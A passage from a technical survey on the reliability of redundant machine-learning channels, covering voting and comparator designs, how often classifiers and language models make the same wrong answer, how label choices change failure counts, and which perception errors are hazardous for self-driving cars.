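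These results assume that the channels fail independently and are equally reliable, that each input has exactly one right output, and that errors spread evenly over the wrong outputs. McAllister and colleagues relaxed the assumptions of equal reliability and evenly spread errors in simulations, but they kept independence throughout.

Without independence, even the two-label figures are too optimistic. If every error in the three-channel example coincided with an error by exactly one other channel, the vote would be wrong on 15% of demands instead of 2.8%, which is worse than using one channel alone.

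### One attractive wrong answer

McAllister and colleagues point out that an even spread of errors is the best case, because when most errors fall on one wrong answer, a large output space behaves like a small one. They simulated five channels that are each right 95% of the time. With four possible outputs and evenly spread errors, picking the most common output was right in 99.994% of cases. They then allowed eleven outputs but sent 99.91% of errors to one of them. Accuracy fell to 99.884%, the same as for a majority vote with two outputs.

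The three-channel example shows how the effect builds up. It still has ten labels, independent errors and a 10% error rate, but one wrong label now takes a growing share of each channel's errors, and the other eight divide the rest evenly:

| Share of errors that go to the most popular wrong label | Matching rate for two wrong channels | Wrong label wins | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% (even spread) | 11% | 0.33% | 2.47% |
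| 50% | 28% | 0.82% | 1.98% |
| 90% | 81% | 2.29% | 0.51% |
| 100% | 100% | 2.80% | 0% |

When channels favor a particular wrong label, each must report the right label more often than that wrong one, not just more often than one time in r. Suppose there are ten labels, and each channel is right on 40% of demands but reports one particular wrong label on 50%. Although 40% is well above the 10% threshold for ten labels, each added channel makes the vote more likely to settle on the wrong label. The threshold can therefore be anywhere up to 50%, depending on how often channels report the most common wrong label.

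For a cautious estimate, McAllister and colleagues recommend calculating as if there were only two outputs. This covers the worst case for matching labels, but not for dependence between the failures.

Kim and colleagues studied a voting method that weighs each answer by the past reliability of the versions that gave it. Its formula includes r, the number of possible outputs, so they had to choose a value for it. Their twenty versions of an aviation program returned decimal numbers, which made the number of possible outputs enormous. But the voter usually received far fewer distinct answers than there were versions, partly because correct versions agree with each other. Kim and colleagues tried setting r either to 20 or to the number of distinct answers received on each run, and noticed no significant difference in performance.

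### Merging and splitting classes

Whoever defines the task also chooses how fine its labels are. For example, two classifiers might report a car, a truck, a pedestrian or an empty road ahead. A tester shows them 1,000 images of trucks. Classifier A is wrong on 80 and classifier B on 50, including 30 that both get wrong. Both report a car in 18 of these 30 cases and an empty road in 4. In the other 8, one reports a car and the other an empty road.

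The tester also shows them 1,000 images of pedestrians, and both are wrong on 20. Both report a car on 6 of those images and a truck on 2. On the other 12, one reports a car and the other a truck.

If the tester merges cars and trucks into a single class, "vehicle", the same outputs give different counts:

| Images | Labels | Both wrong | Same wrong label | Different wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
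| Trucks | Car and truck separate | 30 | 22 | 8 |
| Trucks | Merged | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Pedestrians | Car and truck separate | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Pedestrians | Merged | 20 | 20 | 0 |

Merging the car and truck classes means that mistaking a truck for a car is no longer an error, so most of the simultaneous errors on trucks disappear. It also means that calling a pedestrian a car and calling one a truck count as the same mistake. Across both sets of images, simultaneous errors fall from 50 to 24, and the matching rate rises from 60% to 100%. Splitting a class has the opposite effects.

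The dependence ratio can rise even when joint failures become less frequent. With separate labels, the ratio on truck images is 3% / (8% × 5%) = 7.5. After the labels are merged, classifier A is wrong on 20 of the 1,000 trucks, classifier B on 10 and both on 4, so the ratio is 0.4% / (2% × 1%) = 20. The ratio rises because the joint failure rate falls by a factor of 7.5, while the product of the individual failure rates falls by a factor of 20.

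To predict what the adjudicator in the car will do, a tester has to count failures using the labels that the adjudicator compares. If the tester merges labels only in the score sheet, the count describes a different adjudicator. A comparator that receives separate labels would trigger its fallback for the 12 pedestrians that one classifier reports as a car and the other as a truck, while one that receives only "vehicle" would pass all 12 on. A tester can also group labels by their consequences, as *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) does in part by counting high-severity misclassifications as well as measuring accuracy.

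Numerical outputs have no fixed classes, so whether two answers count as the same depends on a tolerance. In an example from Kim and colleagues, one of five versions returns 3.4 and the other four return 3.3. With a tolerance slightly above 0.1, all five agree. But if the correct answer is 3.5, give or take 0.1, only 3.4 is acceptable, so four of the five agreeing versions are wrong.

An object detector outputs a list of objects, and the tester can compare either whole lists or single entries. Nagao and Machida describe an image with a person, a bicycle and a dog. Two detectors both find the person, one also finds the bicycle, and neither finds the dog. Both detectors are wrong about the image as a whole, but at least one is right on two of the three objects, and both are right on one. Because their lists differ on the bicycle, a count of identical wrong lists would leave out their one shared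 mistake, the missing dog.

Counting by image rather than by object made a large difference in Nagao and Machida's tests. At least one of five different detectors got everything right on 77.1% of images, and at least one was right on 95.6% of objects.

### Machida's count of simultaneous errors

Much of the research on redundant learned components counts simultaneous errors without comparing the wrong labels. Machida's 2019 paper, *N-version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems*, adapted N-version programming to learned models and defined two measures of overlap.

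The intersection of errors is the number of inputs on which two models both err, divided by the smaller of their error counts. For the traffic-light cameras, it is 200 / 500, or 40%. Wen and colleagues later divided by the larger count, which would give 20%. The conjunction of errors is the probability that a single model errs on a second image of a scene, given that it erred on the first.

If two models each err on 20% of inputs and have an intersection of 0.5, both are wrong on 10% of inputs. If a single model also errs on 20% of inputs and has a conjunction of 0.4, it misclassifies both images of a scene 8% of the time.

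In the second paper, Machida, in *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability*, introduced the coverage of errors, which is the share of test samples that at least one model gets right, and the certainty of accurate prediction, which is the share that all models get right. Both depend only on whether each answer is right or wrong. Machida measured them on 10,000 handwritten digits and 2,520 Belgian traffic signs of 62 types:

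| Channels | Digits: at least one right | Digits: all right | Signs: at least one right | Signs: all right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One convolutional network | 98.91% | 98.91% | 94.84% | 94.84% |
| That network plus two other learning methods | 99.34% | 95.61% | 96.59% | 80.91% |
| Three network designs | 99.71% | 97.66% | 97.46% | 87.26% |
| One network on four versions of each image | 99.57% | 90.27% | 96.55% | 65.83% |

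These were small models on simple tests, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest, but they do show that adding channels can reduce how often all of them are right. The single network missed three of the 45 stop signs in the test. Feeding it shifted, rotated and noisy copies of each image did not correct any of the three misses, and the share of stop signs on which all four outputs were right fell to 29%. A second network design recognised all 45 stop signs.

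Higher coverage did not lead to a better vote either. On the digits, the convolutional network made 109 errors, the random forest 293, and the support vector machine 296. At least two of the three were wrong on 193 images, so Machida put the reliability of a majority vote at 98.07%, below the 98.91% of the network alone. If the errors had been independent, the vote's reliability would have been 99.85%.

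According to Machida's overlap figures, the vote corrected the network on 20 images, where the network was wrong and both other methods were right. It lost the network's right answer on 104 images, where both other methods were wrong.

Some of the 193 failures may have no majority instead of a wrong one, because a digit has nine wrong labels and the classifiers can choose different ones. For example, the random forest might report a 3, the support vector machine a 5 and the network an 8. If errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, a wrong digit would win on only about 34 images, and the other 159 would have no majority. If wrong labels always matched, a wrong digit would win on all 193. The network alone makes 109 errors, so the vote gives fewer wrong digits than the network if a wrong digit wins on less than 56% of the failures, although it also gives fewer right ones. Machida's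 figures are not enough to tell whether the share is below 56%.

The missing comparison also matters for Machida's advice to detect errors by running several models and discarding the answer whenever they disagree. He reports that the three methods disagree on about 4.4% of digits, but this is the share that at least one of them got wrong, and it includes 66 images that all three got wrong. If all three gave the same wrong digit for an image, they agreed, and the detector would have missed the error. The true rate of disagreement therefore lies between 3.7% and 4.4%, and up to 0.66% of the digits could be wrong without any warning.

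Machida counts a two-channel system as failed whenever both outputs are wrong, which suits a 1oo2 design but is too broad for a comparator. The three-channel count suits yes-or-no votes, and label votes where a missing answer is as bad as a wrong one. For a label vote with a safe fallback, it is only an upper limit on the number of wrong outputs.

The same applies to later work that counts this way. Nogueira and colleagues counted a group of AI-written programs as passing a test only if a majority of its programs passed. Their figure of 43% of the possible gain therefore describes how much voting helped produce right answers. A voter that can safely withhold an answer might do better at avoiding wrong ones.

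*Characterizing Reliability of Three-version Traffic Sign Classifier System through Diversity Metrics* (Wen and Machida, 2023) used the intersection and conjunction of errors to predict the reliability of redundant classifiers on five sets of traffic signs. Most predictions were within 0.017 of the observed reliability, except when a single network processed three versions of each image. That is close enough to compare designs roughly, but for a system that errs on 2% of signs, 0.017 is almost as large as the error rate.

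## How often models that are both wrong give the same answer

The number of joint failures that a comparator misses depends on how often the two wrong answers match. Machida's studies of redundant classifiers did not measure this rate, but researchers who study language models have measured it repeatedly. They mostly use multiple-choice questions, which make matches easy to identify because each answer is a single letter. However, with only three wrong options, two models will often pick the same one by chance, so a measured rate means little without a chance baseline.

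### Baselines for chance matches

The simplest baseline is the matching rate expected if errors were spread evenly over the wrong options. For a question with r options, this is 1/(r − 1), or one third for four options. If the number of options varies across a test, the baseline is the average of 1/(r − 1) over the questions.

Wrong answers often aren't spread evenly across the options, because models favour some positions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) gave two OpenAI models 48 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The right answer was D for a quarter of the questions, but the models chose D only about 15% of the time. The models still avoided D when Ding reordered the options. If two models never choose D and the right answer is A, B or C, each has only two wrong options left, so when both are wrong they would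 match half the time by chance.

A shuffled baseline allows for such preferences. The tester takes the questions that both models got wrong, deals one model's wrong answers out again in random order, and counts the matches. Thousands of repetitions give the average matching rate that the two models' letter preferences would produce on their own. They also show how often chance alone reaches the observed rate. Suppose that two models are both wrong on 20 questions, and that each answers A ten times, B six times, C three times and D once. The shuffled matching rate is then

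(10² + 6² + 3² + 1²) / 20² = 36.5%

Shuffling can move an answer to a question where it is correct, even though both models got that question wrong. For two models with no letter preference, plain shuffling gives a baseline of 25%, although the true chance rate is 33%. Shuffling only among questions with the same correct letter avoids this problem but needs more data.

The size of the position effect depends on the models. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for patterns in the errors of 24 models. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, which stayed with the letters when Ali rotated the options. But this pattern depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and only a smaller excess remained without that model.

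Neither baseline accounts for questions where one wrong option is especially tempting. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* does so by computing a separate baseline for each question. To judge one pair among 38 models, it takes the wrong answers of the other 36 and calculates how often two of them match on that question. If nearly every model that fails the question chooses the same wrong option, a pair that also chooses it shows little or no excess agreement over chance.

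The appropriate baseline depends on what the tester wants to know. A comparator accepts two matching wrong answers whatever made them match, so how often it misses errors depends on the raw rate. The question-specific baseline is useful for deciding whether to replace one of the models. If a pair matches no more often than other pairs do on the same questions, replacing one model with another from the same pool is unlikely to help much.

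### Error consistency and the Goel measure

Many studies of similar errors never compare the wrong answers at all. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a widely used measure called error consistency. It starts from the share of inputs on which two classifiers are either both right or both wrong, c(obs). For classifiers with accuracies a₁ and a₂ and independent errors, that share would be

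c(exp) = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

Error consistency is the excess over this value, as a fraction of the largest possible excess:

κ = (c(obs) − c(exp)) / (1 − c(exp))

The two traffic-light cameras are both right on 8,700 of 10,000 lights and both wrong on 200, so c(obs) is 0.89. With accuracies of 90% and 95%, c(exp) is 0.86, and κ is 0.03 / 0.14, or 0.21. κ, like a count of simultaneous errors, does not measure whether wrong answers match. Two classifiers that fail on the same half of inputs would have the maximum κ of 1 even if their wrong answers never matched.

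Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, changed the measure so that two different wrong answers count as disagreement. Their version, called CAPA, counts two models as agreeing only when they give the same answer, right or wrong. The chance term changes to match:

c(exp) = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × average of 1/(r − 1)

The rest of the formula stays the same. With two options, wrong answers always match and CAPA equals error consistency. For the two cameras and three colours, the measures compare as follows:

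| Joint failures with the same wrong colour, out of 200 | Matching rate | Error consistency | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 50% | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| 120 (the example) | 60% | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| 200 | 100% | 0.21 | 0.23 |

CAPA rises with the matching rate, but it isn't zero when no wrong answers match, because the cameras are both right more often than independence predicts and CAPA counts this as agreement too. A designer therefore can't work out from CAPA alone how many wrong outputs a comparator would pass on. CAPA's chance term also assumes that errors spread evenly, so it doesn't correct for preferences for particular answer letters.

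The full version of CAPA uses the probabilities that each model assigns to the options. If one model gives two options 49% and 51%, and another gives them 51% and 49%, CAPA treats the models as nearly alike even though their top choices differ. This is sensible for comparing how models work, but a comparator that receives only the chosen labels would detect a disagreement. The simpler version in the table describes such a comparator better.

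Goel and colleagues calculated CAPA for 130 language models on two collections of multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers, so that a developer's near-copies would not inflate the result. More accurate models had more similar errors. Harder questions raised the similarity only slightly, so Goel and colleagues doubt that difficulty explains the trend.

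### Matching rates on two leaderboards

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used the published answers of hundreds of models on two leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face and the other, Helm, by Stanford University. For every pair of models, they counted how often the two gave the same answer on the questions that both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Options per question | Average matching rate | Even-spread baseline |
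|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 3 to 10, mostly 10 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 4 | 60% | 33.3% |

Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm exceeded the baseline. The Hugging Face rate matches that of two models choosing evenly among about 2.4 wrong options, although most questions had nine. The extra options therefore help a comparator detect errors far less than their number suggests.

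Some pairs of models almost always gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer did so on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company had publicly stated a connection between them. A designer who paired these two because they came from different suppliers would have gained almost nothing.

Models from the same company had a higher matching rate, but in the Helm data, accuracy had a larger effect. Kim, Garg and colleagues' regression on that data predicts a matching rate of about 74% for two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation above average in accuracy, and 52% for two models that are each one standard deviation below average.

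This need not mean that better models reason more alike. Kim, Garg and colleagues point out that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and better models may choose these more often. Mistakes in the reference answers could also raise the matching rate. Suppose that 2% of four-option questions have a wrong reference answer, that both models give the true answer to these, and that their other joint errors match a third of the time. If both models are marked wrong on the same 30% of questions, the matching rate is 38%. If they improve until they are both marked wrong on the same 5%, it rises to 60%, because the faulty questions now make up two fifths of the joint errors.

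Faulty reference answers are unlikely to explain the whole Helm result. For a pair that is jointly wrong on a quarter of all questions, they would raise agreement on those questions to 60% only if they affected a tenth of all questions. However, checking the reference answers to questions that both channels "fail" becomes more important for testers as the channels become more accurate.

Matching errors can also inflate accuracy estimates. Kim, Garg and colleagues scored models against one strong model's answers instead of the true ones, as developers often do when human labels are expensive. With each strong model they used, weaker models looked more accurate than they were, because a wrong answer that matched the strong model's counted as right.

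### Ding's shuffled baseline

Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. For each Claude model, Ding took the questions that both it and GPT-4.1 got wrong, counted how often their answers matched, and compared that count with a shuffled baseline.

| Claude model | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Matching rate | Shuffled baseline | Chance of so many matches |
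|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | 67% | 31% | 0.3% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 71% | 38% | 0.5% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | 50% | 27% | 7% |

Two of the three baselines are below the 33% that an even spread would give, possibly because the reshuffled letters could land on right answers. Against a fixed baseline of one third, the chance of so many matches becomes 0.9% for Haiku, 0.4% for Sonnet and 18% for Opus. The Haiku and Sonnet results therefore don't depend on which baseline Ding used, and the Opus result could be luck under either.

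The rates are very uncertain because there are so few joint errors. Ten matches in fifteen are compatible with a true rate from 38% to 88%. The three comparisons also share GPT-4.1's answers and many of the same questions, so they are not independent. Ding calls the check exploratory. The check supports the claim that models from different companies give the same wrong answer more often than expected by chance, but its matching rates can't be used in a safety calculation.

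On six of the 46 questions, all four models were wrong. For one of these, the reference answer is B and every model answered D. Ding notes that a minority of GPQA questions seem ambiguous or mislabelled, so some of these matching answers may not be errors.

The models also repeated their shared errors consistently. Ding asked each question many times and recorded how often each model gave its most common answer. On questions where GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, GPT-4.1 gave it about 85% of the time and the Claude models about 78%. Asking each model several times would therefore not have exposed most of these errors.

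### Fifteen models and Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions, without internet access. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The same kinds of question misled them. For example, when the right answer was "none of the above" or "both", the models tended to choose a concrete option that sounded plausible.

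Manrique and colleagues give no chance baseline for the 87%, and the correct baseline depends on how they counted. If the figure is the share of pairs of failing models that match, the baseline is 33%, assuming wrong answers are spread evenly across the options. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, the baseline is much higher. It averages 67% when two models fail and is always 100% when only one does. The 87% is probably well above chance on either reading, but it shouldn't be treated as the same measure as the 60% from Helm.

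A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. On 43 of the 305 questions, at least one model was right but the majority vote was not.

The majority vote of the 15 models that Manrique and colleagues tested was almost ten points more accurate than the models' average of 74.6%, and it beat 11 of them individually. They nevertheless conclude that voting doesn't help because the models fail together. Dependence certainly hurt the vote, since 15 independent models with the same average accuracy would have produced a correct majority about 98% of the time. But the vote lost to the best model partly because that model had only one vote among 15, and many of the others were much weaker.

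Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found the same effect in smaller groups. Chen formed all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models and compared each group's majority vote with its best member. On average, the vote was ten percentage points worse on a hard set of questions and two points worse on an easier one. But mixed groups of models with similar accuracy beat repeated answers from the best single model by 2.7 points on average.

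The matching rate, which is how often two models that are both wrong give the same answer, affects majority votes on questions that most of the models get wrong. On those questions, a wrong answer can win a majority only if enough of the models give that same answer.

### Choosing models that err differently

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tests whether combining models from different families avoids shared errors, using 15 open models and five sets of true-or-false claims. Because only two verdicts are possible, models that are all wrong about a claim give the same answer, so a comparator can't detect the error.

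Two kinds of simple classifier extracted each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one kind, choosing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other kind, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share changed little because, in the formula for joint errors, correlation accounted for only about half of the total and the individual error rates accounted for the rest. Joint acceptance varied from 0.5% to 29% between pairs, so choosing accurate models mattered more than choosing different families.

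Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to catch some shared errors without a reference answer. They give both models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. If both accept the false claim and reject the true one, they also share an error, but the check misses it because their answers are consistent. The check caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset, when Gorbett and colleagues used the models' written answers and corrected for a tendency to say yes.

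Choosing models that write differently from one another modestly reduced wrong majority answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity* estimated how differently 38 models compose text by compressing their answers to open-ended prompts together and measuring how much structure the answers shared. Groups of five chosen for high diversity gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other groups of similar accuracy. The diverse groups also gave slightly more right majority answers (72.4 compared with 71.6) and failed to reach a majority slightly more often. One would expect this pattern if the members' errors matched less often.

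### Questions that defeat every model

Chen mainly studies how often all the models in a group get the same question wrong. No vote or selection rule can correct these errors, as with Nagao and Machida's object detectors.

Researchers usually report the average correlation between pairs of models instead. Chen proves that this average can't determine the all-wrong rate for three or more models because, as explained earlier for 2oo3 votes, the same pairwise overlaps are compatible with different triple overlaps.

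Chen's model of a common cause shows why this matters more in large groups. Suppose that 5% of questions defeat every model, and that on the rest each model errs independently 10% of the time. With m models, the all-wrong rate is

5% + 95% × 0.1ᵐ

The rate is 5.95% for two models, 5.1% for three and almost exactly 5% for ten, so adding more models soon stops helping. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations would instead predict that the rate keeps falling towards zero.

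Chen measured the all-wrong rate on several tasks:

| Task | Models | Questions | All models wrong | Rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 67 | 330 | 17 | 5.2% (3.0–8.1%) |
| Harder competition mathematics | 67 | 298 | 13 | 4.4% (2.3–7.3%) |
| Programming problems | 18 | 63 | 5 | 7.9% (2.6–17.6%) |
| GPQA science questions with four options | 52 | 130 | 0 | 0% (0–3%) |

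For MATH-500, the rate predicted from the correlations among all 67 models was 2.3%, less than half the observed rate. The gap grew with group size, as the common-cause model implies. But the counts of all-wrong questions are small, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

The science questions stand out because the models never all failed on the same one. They were also the only multiple-choice task in the table, so the difference could come from the subject or from the format. To separate the two, Chen took 79 of the GPQA questions, removed the answer options and asked the models to write their own answers. Five language models judged the answers. Every model failed on ten of the questions without the options (12.7%, 95% interval 6.2% to 22.0%), compared with none when the options were included. Average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%, and the best model's accuracy fell from 91% to 77%.

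The subject can't explain the change, since the questions were the same. Ten questions moved in one direction and none in the other, which is very unlikely to be luck. But the grading changed along with the format. A program can check a letter, but written answers need a judge, and a panel that was too strict would have raised the all-wrong rate. The judges agreed well with each other, but agreement between language models is weak evidence that they are right.

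Lucky guesses probably explain much of the difference. If twenty models guess at random among four options, the chance that all of them miss is only 0.3%. An all-wrong rate near zero on a multiple-choice test doesn't show that at least one model knows each answer. A lucky answer is of little use in a redundant system, because the adjudicator can't identify which channel was lucky.

Chen's experiment does not measure how often the models' wrong answers match. Its all-wrong rate of 12.7% counts the ten questions that every model got wrong, whether or not their answers matched. Written answers can be wrong in many more ways, which would reduce matching if the errors spread out, but the Hugging Face results show that they may not. Measuring the matching rate would require someone to decide which wrong answers mean the same thing.

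### From language models to perception networks

Geirhos and colleagues found direct evidence that perception networks fail on the same images when they tested sixteen image classifiers, all trained on the ImageNet photo collection. On line drawings of objects, the highest error consistency between two networks was 0.793, although they differed in design and one had 121 layers and the other 18. On images that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, a standard network and one modelled on the primate visual system scored 0.711. Pairs of people scored 0.331 on average.

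Error consistency doesn't measure whether two networks gave the same wrong label, but matching wrong labels are likely on images that combine one object's shape with another's texture. Earlier work by Geirhos found that ImageNet networks tend to follow texture more than shape, so two of them shown a cat with an elephant's skin would probably both answer "elephant". Geirhos and colleagues recorded which of sixteen categories each network chose but used only whether the choice was right. The same kind of data could also be used to calculate how often two networks give the same wrong answer.

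The percentages from language models should not be used in a calculation for a car. Matching wrong answers might be less common in perception, for two reasons. Exam writers choose wrong options that are meant to tempt, while the classes of a traffic-sign classifier follow from the signs themselves. Language models also learn from largely overlapping collections of text, whereas a car can combine a camera with a radar. But some signs look so alike that nearly every misreading of one would give the same wrong label.

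Chen's format effect may also have a counterpart in sign recognition. A classifier that must choose one label for a cropped image of a sign can be right by elimination, as in a multiple-choice test. A detector that must first find the sign in a full scene has no list of candidates to choose from. Joint failure rates from cropped images could therefore underestimate those for the complete task, although Chen's data can't show by how much.

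The methods carry over better than the numbers do. A sign classifier has no option letters, but it may favour classes common in its training data, and shuffling corrects for that. The classes are fixed, so a tester can also shuffle the wrong labels separately for each true class, which makes a large difference when signs have obvious lookalikes.

Suppose that half of two classifiers' joint errors are on 60 km/h signs, which each misreads as 80 four times out of five and as 50 otherwise. The other half are on 100 km/h signs, which each misreads as 120 four times out of five and as 70 otherwise. If 68% of the wrong labels match, that is twice the 34% baseline the tester gets by shuffling all the labels together. Shuffling within each true class gives a baseline of 68%, so the classifiers match no more often than their tendency to confuse the same signs would predict. The comparator still passes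 on a wrong speed limit in 68% of their joint errors.

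## Hazardous and benign misclassifications

In the speed-limit example, the comparator passes on a limit that is too high in 64% of the classifiers' joint errors and one that is too low in 4%. A car that misreads a 60 km/h sign as 80 drives too fast, but misreading it as 50 only slows traffic. A tester measuring how often redundancy fails to prevent speeding should therefore count only the 64%.

An error is hazardous if acting on it would lead to the harm that the system is meant to prevent, and benign otherwise, though a benign error may still reduce comfort or availability.

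### From labels to actions to harm

To decide which errors count, the tester lists the car's response to each label and marks the combinations of true situation and response that lead to harm. A joint failure counts only if the channels' errors together produce one of these combinations.

The earlier examples assumed that only a report of red calls for braking. Now suppose that the car also stops for amber, and that a camera can report that there is no light. The harm is a collision with crossing traffic after the car runs a red light.

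| Label | Action | If the light is red | If the light is green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Stop | Correct | Unneeded stop |
| Amber | Stop | Wrong but benign | Unneeded stop |
| Green | Drive on | Hazardous | Correct |
| No light | Drive on | Hazardous | Wrong but benign |

In a 1oo2 design, one call to stop is enough. When both cameras are wrong about a red light, the result depends on the actions behind their labels:

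| Camera A | Camera B | Same wrong label? | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Green | Yes | Runs the light |
| Green | No light | No | Runs the light |
| Amber | Amber | Yes | Stops |
| Amber | Green | No | Stops |

Green and "no light" are different labels but the same hazardous failure. A count of identical wrong outputs would exclude that pair but include two reports of amber, which are harmless. A count of simultaneous errors would include all four rows, although the car runs the light in only two of them.

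As with merged labels, the tester has to apply the mapping from labels to actions at the same point as the car does. If one network reports green and the other "no light" at a red light, a comparator that receives labels would make the car brake, while one that receives actions would let it run the light. The mapping also depends on the car's software as much as on the networks. If the designers make the car stop whenever a camera reports no light at a junction where the map shows one, every such report at a red light becomes benign, although the cameras err as often as before.

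Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, work backwards from dangerous vehicle behaviour to the perception errors that could cause it. For a car approaching a stationary vehicle, they list interrupted or insufficient braking, which can lead to a collision with the vehicle ahead, and needlessly hard braking, which can cause another vehicle to hit the car from behind. This approach also includes errors unrelated to labels, such as a wrong distance.

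Sources disagree about whether unneeded hard braking is hazardous. Jack Weast of the chip maker Intel argues that sensing failures matter only if they could lead to a safety incident. His *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) treats false detections as a matter of comfort as long as other drivers keep a safe distance. BMW's *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* is stricter and has a separate safety requirement for false-positive braking, which an unwarranted emergency stop would compromise. Since other drivers often follow too closely, it makes sense to treat a rear-end collision as a separate harm, with its own marked combinations and count of joint failures.

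### Demands on which the hazard is possible

A car can run a light only when it is red, so the rate of joint misses should be a share of red lights, not of all lights. A miss here is any report that would let the car drive on at a red light. Suppose 4,000 of the 10,000 lights in the test are red, and each camera misses 40 of them, including 8 that both miss.

| Denominator | Each camera misses | Both miss | Dependence ratio | Error correlation |
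|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 red lights | 1% | 0.2% | 20 | 0.19 |
| All 10,000 lights | 0.4% | 0.08% | 50 | 0.20 |

Including lights other than red lowers the joint rate and raises the dependence ratio. The pair therefore looks both safer and more dependent, although the cameras have not changed. If the hazard is possible on a fraction f of demands, calculating over all demands multiplies the ratio by 1/f but hardly changes the correlation. With f = 0.4, cameras that miss red lights independently would appear to have a ratio of 2.5 instead of 1.

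Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, build this restriction into a safety argument for perception systems. They split the probability of a crash due to misperception into three factors:

P(crash) = P(scenario) × P(misperception | scenario) × P(crash | scenario and misperception)

The scenario is a situation in which a wrong action by the car could cause a crash, such as waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. The misperception is a pattern of errors that could cause that action. An example is failing to detect a vehicle within 20 metres, which can happen only when a vehicle is that close. The product includes the scenario's frequency once, as the first factor. If a tester divides the cameras' joint misses by all 10,000 lights and then multiplies by the 40% of lights that are red, they count the frequency twice and get 0.032% instead of the correct 0.08%.

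The denominator of a failure rate has to be based on the true situation, not on the channels' reports. Suppose a car's log stores an encounter only if at least one camera detected a traffic light. The log then omits every red light that both cameras reported as "no light", so the tester misses some of the failures that defeat the 1oo2 design.

### Speed and distance

The same error can be harmless at one speed and fatal at another. Under full braking of 8 m/s², a car needs about 14 metres to stop from 15 m/s (54 km/h) and 56 metres from 30 m/s. If the car's two cameras both fail to report a stationary vehicle until it is 40 metres away, the car can still stop from the lower speed, but from the higher speed it hits the vehicle at about 16 m/s, even if it brakes immediately. A tester could therefore score identical camera outputs as a benign delay or as a hazardous joint failure, depending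 on the car's speed.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima calculated how severe such a collision could be. Their car approaches a stationary vehicle at 15 m/s, starts braking gently from 117.5 metres away, then stops braking for a while because of an error. If it stops braking for less than 1.97 seconds in total, it can always recover by braking harder later. Between 1.97 and 2.29 seconds, it could hit the vehicle at up to 5.3 m/s, which falls into the lowest of four injury classes. Above 3.57 seconds, the impact could exceed 10.3 m/s, the threshold of the highest class. These are worst cases, because an interruption of the same length at a less critical moment does less damage.

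A single list of hazardous errors may be too coarse. Salay and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation for each level of severity, using separate scenarios and error patterns for each. In the left-turn example, a faster oncoming vehicle makes the crash more severe, and fewer missed detections may be enough to cause it.

Distance can also make errors irrelevant. Weast gives the examples of sensors missing an object a mile away or one 50 metres off the side of the road, where the car would have done the same thing had it seen the object. But a small numerical error can still be hazardous. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes a car travelling at 30 m/s with a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead. A position error of 5 metres, or about 3%, can place that vehicle at the roadside when it is actually in the car's lane.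 In that case the car doesn't start braking at 3 m/s² as it should.

### Safety-critical misses and ghosts

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define hazardous sensing errors by their effect on a self-driving car's choice of action. Their planner gives each possible action a value and picks the highest. Unsafe actions have a value of minus infinity, so the car takes one only because of a sensing error. A safety-critical miss occurs when the action rated best from the sensor data is unsafe. A safety-critical ghost occurs when every action is rated unsafe from the sensor data although a safe one exists, so the car brakes hard. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a ghost dangerous when the car is moving fast and another vehicle is behind it.

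They propose three sensing subsystems that vote on whether an action is safe, with at least two having to accept it. To bound the risk, they call two failures one-sided c-approximately independent if

P(both) ≤ c × P(first) × P(second)

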